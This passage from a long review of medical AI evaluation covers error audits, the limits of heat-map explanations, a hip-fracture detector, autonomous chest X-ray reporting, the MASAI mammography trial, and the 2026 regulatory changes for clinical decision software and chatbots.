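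The auditors then collect the test data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model. They rarely need its code, since most of the benefit comes from submitting new cases and seeing the answers. In the testing stage they look for patterns across all known errors, compare subgroups, and try to make the model fail with altered or unusually difficult images. A right answer for a bad reason also counts as an error, as when a skin cancer model relies on a surgeon's ink marks. Finally the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, move the cut-off or narrow the intended use. A hospital can add a human check or stop using the system for some or all patients. Liu and colleagues like the idea of agreeing beforehand on a minimum performance below which the hospital switches the system off immediately.

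Examining a model's errors does not always reveal what it has learned. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an audit of where the images in a retina dataset came from. All the images showing diabetic retinopathy came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, and those in the six other classes came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width correctly separated diabetic retinopathy from the other classes for 11,221 of 11,223 images. Models that had reached over 90% accuracy on this dataset might have learned to recognise the collection rather than the disease, and they would have made few errors to examine.

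Audits also require a combination of skills that neither medical nor technical courses normally teach, as Liu and colleagues note. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists has recommended that each practice appoint a radiologist to audit its AI, but suitable people are rare. Many hospitals also don't routinely record the true diagnosis for every case, so auditors may have to rely on complaints and incident reports.

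### Why explanations are not a substitute

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), also part of her thesis, Oakden-Rayner, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam argue that a simpler safeguard many people hope for does not work for individual patients. The system would explain each decision, and the doctor would judge whether the explanation makes sense. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the model.

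A heat map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not which features it used there. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have used signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart, or a texture left by the X-ray machine. Doctors tend to assume it used whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam cite an experiment in which untrained networks produced reassuring maps, and another in which small changes to an image made the model's answer wrong but left the map looking the same. Other studies found that explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's serious mistakes, which would add to automation bias.

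They do think heat maps help auditors, who can look at many of them together. That is how researchers noticed that the skin cancer model was responding to ink. For decisions about individual patients, they would rather rely on thorough testing. Doctors have used paracetamol for over a century without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it is safe and effective. The comparison is fair for accuracy, but patients may also want an explanation so that they can challenge a decision, and a trial can't provide one.

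### The hip-fracture model

Oakden-Rayner and her colleagues applied these ideas to their own hip-fracture detector, which they had trained on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The reader study compared the model with five radiologists on 400 other images from the same hospital, half of them with fractures. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969.

The radiologists' figure depends on how one averages their results. Suppose a cautious doctor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and a stricter doctor has the reverse. They may be equally skilled and lie on the same curve, but the curve bulges upwards, so the average of their figures (82.5% for both sensitivity and specificity) falls below it. A model that only equals the doctors can then seem to beat them. The team avoided this by fitting a summary curve to all five radiologists, and the model still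 came out ahead. However, the radiologists did not have the clinical information about the patients that they would have had at work.

At a cut-off chosen beforehand, the model found 95.5% of the fractures and cleared 99.5% of the healthy hips. The team then ran it on 81 images from Stanford. The AUC was still 0.98, but at the same cut-off sensitivity fell to 75%, so the model missed 10 of 40 fractures. This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If fractures score lower at Stanford than in Adelaide but still higher than Stanford's healthy hips, the AUC barely changes while many fractures fall below the cut-off. The team could not say why the scores had shifted. Lowering the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%, but they chose the new value after seeing the results. With only 40 fractures, the true sensitivity at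 the old cut-off could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Even at 86%, the system would be unsafe to install at Stanford without adjusting it first.

The audit also found that the model made ten errors on the 400 Adelaide images, three of them among the six images of hips with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a badly deformed joint. Its error rate was 50% for these hips and 2.5% overall. Six abnormal hips are too few to establish an error rate, but enough for a hospital to know what to watch for. The model also missed one badly displaced fracture that a radiologist would be expected to see. From the heat maps, Oakden-Rayner suspected that the model follows a curve along the inner edge of the hip, and that the broken pieces had lined up by chance to form a similar curve. She called this speculative because it rested on one case.

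The planned subgroup tests revealed less. The team saw no obviously strange behaviour in them, although the radiologists did better than the model on one type, subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.964 on only nine cases. The team found the most serious failure by trying the model at a second hospital, which only about a third of the studies in one review had done.

They could not compare patients of different races because they had no data on race for Adelaide. That gap matters more because *Reading Race* (2021), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, found that AI models can recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays. A developer can't rule out racial bias by leaving race out of the data, since the model may infer it from the image. Recognising race doesn't prove that a model treats patients differently, but somebody needs to check, and that requires a test set that records race.

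Oakden-Rayner writes in the thesis that she does not believe this kind of evaluation can replace clinical trials. Her team planned to test the hip-fracture model in a randomised trial next.

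## 2020 to 2026: payment, systems without a doctor, and the results of clinical trials

On 3 September 2020, Medicare granted its first "new technology add-on payment" for AI software, according to the American College of Radiology article *A New Era*. The product, Viz LVO (also called ContaCT), checks CT scans for blockages in the brain's large arteries. If it finds one, it alerts the specialist who can remove the clot, before a radiologist has read the scan. Hospitals could bill up to $1,040 per use.

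In *The Medical AI Floodgates Open, at a Cost of $1000 per Patient* (2020), Oakden-Rayner was largely pleased, though she had reason to be suspicious because Medicare's payments had spread CAD through American clinics. To win the payment, the manufacturer, Viz.ai, had to prove a "substantial clinical improvement". It showed that specialists heard about strokes sooner and started treatment sooner. It also submitted scores for patients' disability and brain damage at various points up to 90 days after the stroke, and patients did better with the software. She wrote that this was finally evidence of a clinical improvement from a radiology AI system.

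The outcome data came from only 43 patients. Oakden-Rayner conceded that she would normally criticise such a small sample, but she was reassured by shorter treatment times in about 80 further patients and by notification times in almost 5,000. The time data support the claim about speed much better than the claim about disability. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues later tested the software in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), a trial in which four Houston-area hospitals switched on the alerts in random order. Treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the alerts on. With 243 patients, the trial was too small to show whether the alerts helped more patients regain their independence.

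Some critics said that the time saving came from skipping the radiologist and had little to do with AI. Oakden-Rayner replied that the United States had perhaps 200 to 400 of these specialists and over a million stroke admissions a year, so they could not read every scan. She estimated that the software would cut their load from a million scans to 100,000. Her figure is too low because it leaves out the patients with a blockage. If one patient in ten had a blockage, software with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 90,000 real blockages and 90,000 false ones. The specialists would still read less than a fifth of the scans, which is enough for her argument.

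The price was harder to defend. Viz.ai charged a subscription of about $25,000 a year, and Medicare set the maximum payment so that a hospital with 25 patients could recover that cost. Oakden-Rayner calculated that a hospital using the software a thousand times in 2021 might collect a million dollars, though she wasn't sure whether some safeguard would prevent it. Such payments last three years, according to Health Imaging's *How CMS Grants New Technology Add-On Payments and Determines Substantial Similarity*.

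She doubted many other products could follow the same path. If Viz LVO misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan as usual, so the patient should be no worse off than without the software. She could not think of another use of AI with so little obvious risk.

### Normal X-rays without a radiologist

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does not have that safeguard. It writes and files reports without a radiologist for the chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest. In March 2022 Oxipit announced that the product had European certification, the first for autonomous reporting in radiology. According to *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a commentary by the British consultancy Hardian Health, no peer-reviewed study of ChestLink's performance existed at the time. Oxipit said its pilot sites had seen no clinically relevant errors.

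European rules put diagnostic software in the highest risk class if its decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, and one class lower if they could cause serious deterioration. ChestLink is in the lower of the two. Hardian Health supposes Oxipit argued that a missed abnormality might make a patient seriously ill but would not be fatal. The consultancy finds this reasonable, since an X-ray that can wait three months in a backlog is hardly urgent.

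Oakden-Rayner discussed systems of this kind in "No doctor required: autonomy, anomalies, and magic puddings" (March 2023). She objected to the term "normal detector", which she said "makes us think that the model is only responsible for low risk findings" (quoted in Bjarnason's notes on the post). To call an X-ray normal, software has to rule out every disease an X-ray can show. If it clears a patient with lung cancer, it has missed the cancer, just as a radiologist who made the same call would have.

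This also makes such a system very hard to test. The maker of a pneumothorax detector can collect a few hundred cases of pneumothorax, with and without chest drains, but the maker of a detector of normal X-rays would need enough cases of every dangerous disease, including the rare and subtle ones. Hidden stratification could then involve any chest disease, and a single sensitivity for "abnormal" X-rays, which averages over all of them, can hide poor performance on one.

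The first independent evidence came out in the same month as the post. Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark ran ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, supplied the reference answers. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, gives figures that work out as follows:

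| | Abnormal (1,100) | Normal (429) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Reported as normal by ChestLink | 10 | 120 | 130 |

Sensitivity was 99.1%. Specificity was only 28%, so correct automatic reports covered 7.8% of all the X-rays and 11.6% of those from outpatients. Ten of the 130 automatic reports were wrong, but nine of the errors concerned trivial findings such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was a missed pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The signs on his X-ray were very faint, and the radiologist on duty missed them too. A CT scan revealed the pneumonia five hours later. One critical miss in 130 reports is too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

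The hospitals' own radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, against 99.1% for ChestLink, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, because ChestLink reached its figure by passing 72% of the normal X-rays to somebody else, which a radiologist cannot do. The reference answers also counted harmless variations as abnormal, and a busy radiologist may notice an extra rib without mentioning it. The comparison for critical findings is fairer, and the software did better there too, with 99.8% against 93.5%. Any objection to ChestLink has to take into account how often radiologists miss things.

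Oxipit advises hospitals to audit the software on past cases, then run it under supervision before letting it report alone. A team at University Hospital Birmingham did such an audit on 82,761 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of the 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had called normal. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the team considered 15 of these disagreements clinically significant. If all 45,713 X-rays that clinicians had not called normal were abnormal, the sensitivity was again 99.1%.

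Fifteen serious disagreements in some 10,000 automatic reports is a low rate, but the team compared ChestLink with the existing reports, not with a fresh reading by specialists. A language-processing program had sorted those reports into normal and abnormal. If the radiologist and ChestLink both missed a tumour, the audit counted that as agreement. In Denmark, the radiologist also missed the one critical case that ChestLink missed.

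Nash, Vaz and colleagues argue for such systems in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026). Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Patients whose X-rays show cancer would benefit from a shorter queue. But British law requires a human to sign each report, so ChestLink cannot work alone there. Nash and colleagues want the law changed, but only once regulators have set safety thresholds.

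Some of the risks Nash and colleagues describe would not show up in an accuracy study. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image can't identify that need. Hospitals usually find mistakes when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, but nobody looks again at X-rays that the software has cleared. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. At the Birmingham rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain one or two serious errors, so a hospital would need a large sample to notice if the software got worse.

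In May 2023 Oakden-Rayner told the Sydney Morning Herald that autonomous systems could exist but had to be "tested very, very tightly", according to *A new breed of AI is changing healthcare* (2023), a notice from her professional college, RANZCR. She added that people are legally and morally responsible for medical decisions and that autonomous systems take some of that away from them.

### What randomised trials found

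In September 2020, the month of the Medicare decision, an international group that included Oakden-Rayner published two checklists for trials of medical AI. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of results. Both add items to standards that medical journals already used for other treatments, but neither requires anyone to run a trial. Researchers should state which version of the software they tested, what skills its users need, how they handled poor-quality images, how the output contributed to clinical decisions, and how they analysed the software's errors. Recording the version partly answers the objection that software changes too fast for trials, because a hospital can check whether it is buying the product that researchers tested.

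The most important trial so far is the Swedish MASAI trial of AI in mammography, the field in which CAD had failed. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the software's marks as they read. The AI group required 44% fewer readings than the standard group.

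*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an early safety check on the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the same rate of false alarms in both groups. The results for the whole trial are:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
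| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter most here. They include the cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. Their number is also much closer to a patient outcome than the number of cancers found. In the results The Lancet published on 31 January 2026, there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the ratio as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

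The trial was designed to show that screening with AI is not appreciably worse than screening without it, and it succeeded. It did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise in their rate. Headlines nevertheless reported a benefit, for example ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The AI group did have fewer large and invasive interval cancers, but these counts are subdivisions of a total that differed between the groups by about eleven women.

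The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have grown and been harder to treat later. Others might never have troubled the woman, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping her. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a July 2026 position paper, is more hopeful because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because if AI merely found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group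 next time.

Still, MASAI is the kind of evidence that Oakden-Rayner had asked for in 2018. Radiologists used the software in daily practice, so the results already include the effects of any automation bias. Like the English trial of CAD, though, MASAI did not test the software with radiologists who would otherwise read alone, as most do in the United States. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review of studies published up to 2025, notes that the increase in detection comes from one randomised trial in one country with one AI system. Across the studies it pooled, AI working alone had an average AUC of 0.89, but the expected range in a new programme was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that AI is well supported as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

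In the same month, the company Vara obtained European certification that, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, allows its software to report normal breast screening examinations in 32 countries with no radiologist looking at them. The MASAI results can't justify this, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The physician Robin Blackstone would probably still welcome it. In *AI Reads First* (November 2026), Blackstone criticises two radiologists who want AI for paperwork only, arguing that cancers are missed in reading the images, not in the paperwork. That is a good reason to use AI on the images, but it doesn't settle whether someone should check the AI's normal reports. A trial could directly compare reporting with and without that check.

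AI has done less well in trials in other fields. Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Detection of Advanced Neoplasias*, randomly assigned 3,213 people in Spain with a positive stool test to colonoscopy with or without software that marks polyps. Doctors found advanced growths, the ones most likely to be or become cancer, in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it. They found more very small polyps with the software. This is close to what Genin and Grote had feared, since the software would have looked successful in a trial that counted every polyp.

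### Lighter rules in 2026

While this evidence was coming in, American regulators were requiring less of it. On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on clinical decision support, software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law exempts such software from device regulation if the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. Under the FDA's earlier guidance, software that gave only one recommendation usually fell outside the exemption. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software when only one option makes clinical sense. CAD and ChestLink are still regulated as devices, because the law does not exempt software that analyses medical images. The new guidance matters more for programs that read a patient's notes and suggest a treatment, many of which now use language models.

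There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A program that reminds a doctor of a standard treatment is much like a textbook, and a small company could not afford a trial for each such product. Delay also does harm if the advice would have prevented mistakes. Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland respond in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) that research now has to keep up with deployment. The exemption relies on doctors to check the advice, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so, particularly when the software offers a single answer and the doctor has little time.

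Also in January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval, which puts it further up Oakden-Rayner's ladder of risk. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes drugs with a high potential for abuse. Many people stop taking a drug because they can't get an appointment to renew it, and for someone with high blood pressure, a lapse of a few months can be more dangerous than a routine renewal. But a renewal is sometimes the only time a doctor notices that a patient's kidneys have got worse or that a new drug interacts with the old one.

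Doctors in Utah review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system works alone. Even if they find no mistakes, the true error rate could be about 1.2%. The review also shows only whether a doctor agrees with the decision, not what happens to the patient. To learn that, the state would have to compare missed doses and hospital admissions between patients who use the system and similar patients who don't.

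Consumer chatbots have no such review. In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* (2025), Alex Ruani complains that companies have rushed chatbots to the public since 2022 without the mandatory checks that apply to medicines and devices. Companies often point to exam results, as Babylon did in 2018. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, a 2026 keynote, ranks the kinds of evidence for medical AI and puts exam-style performance at the bottom.

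The randomised experiment in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) shows why. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. Users often left out important details, and sometimes did not act on a right answer from the model. The models date from 2024 and newer ones are much better, so the figures are out of date, but a test without users would still miss the problem.

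The best argument for chatbots is that many people who ask them about a symptom at night have no doctor to ask. For those people, the fair comparison is with a search engine or no help at all. In the British experiment, the chatbots of 2024 did no better than the search engine.
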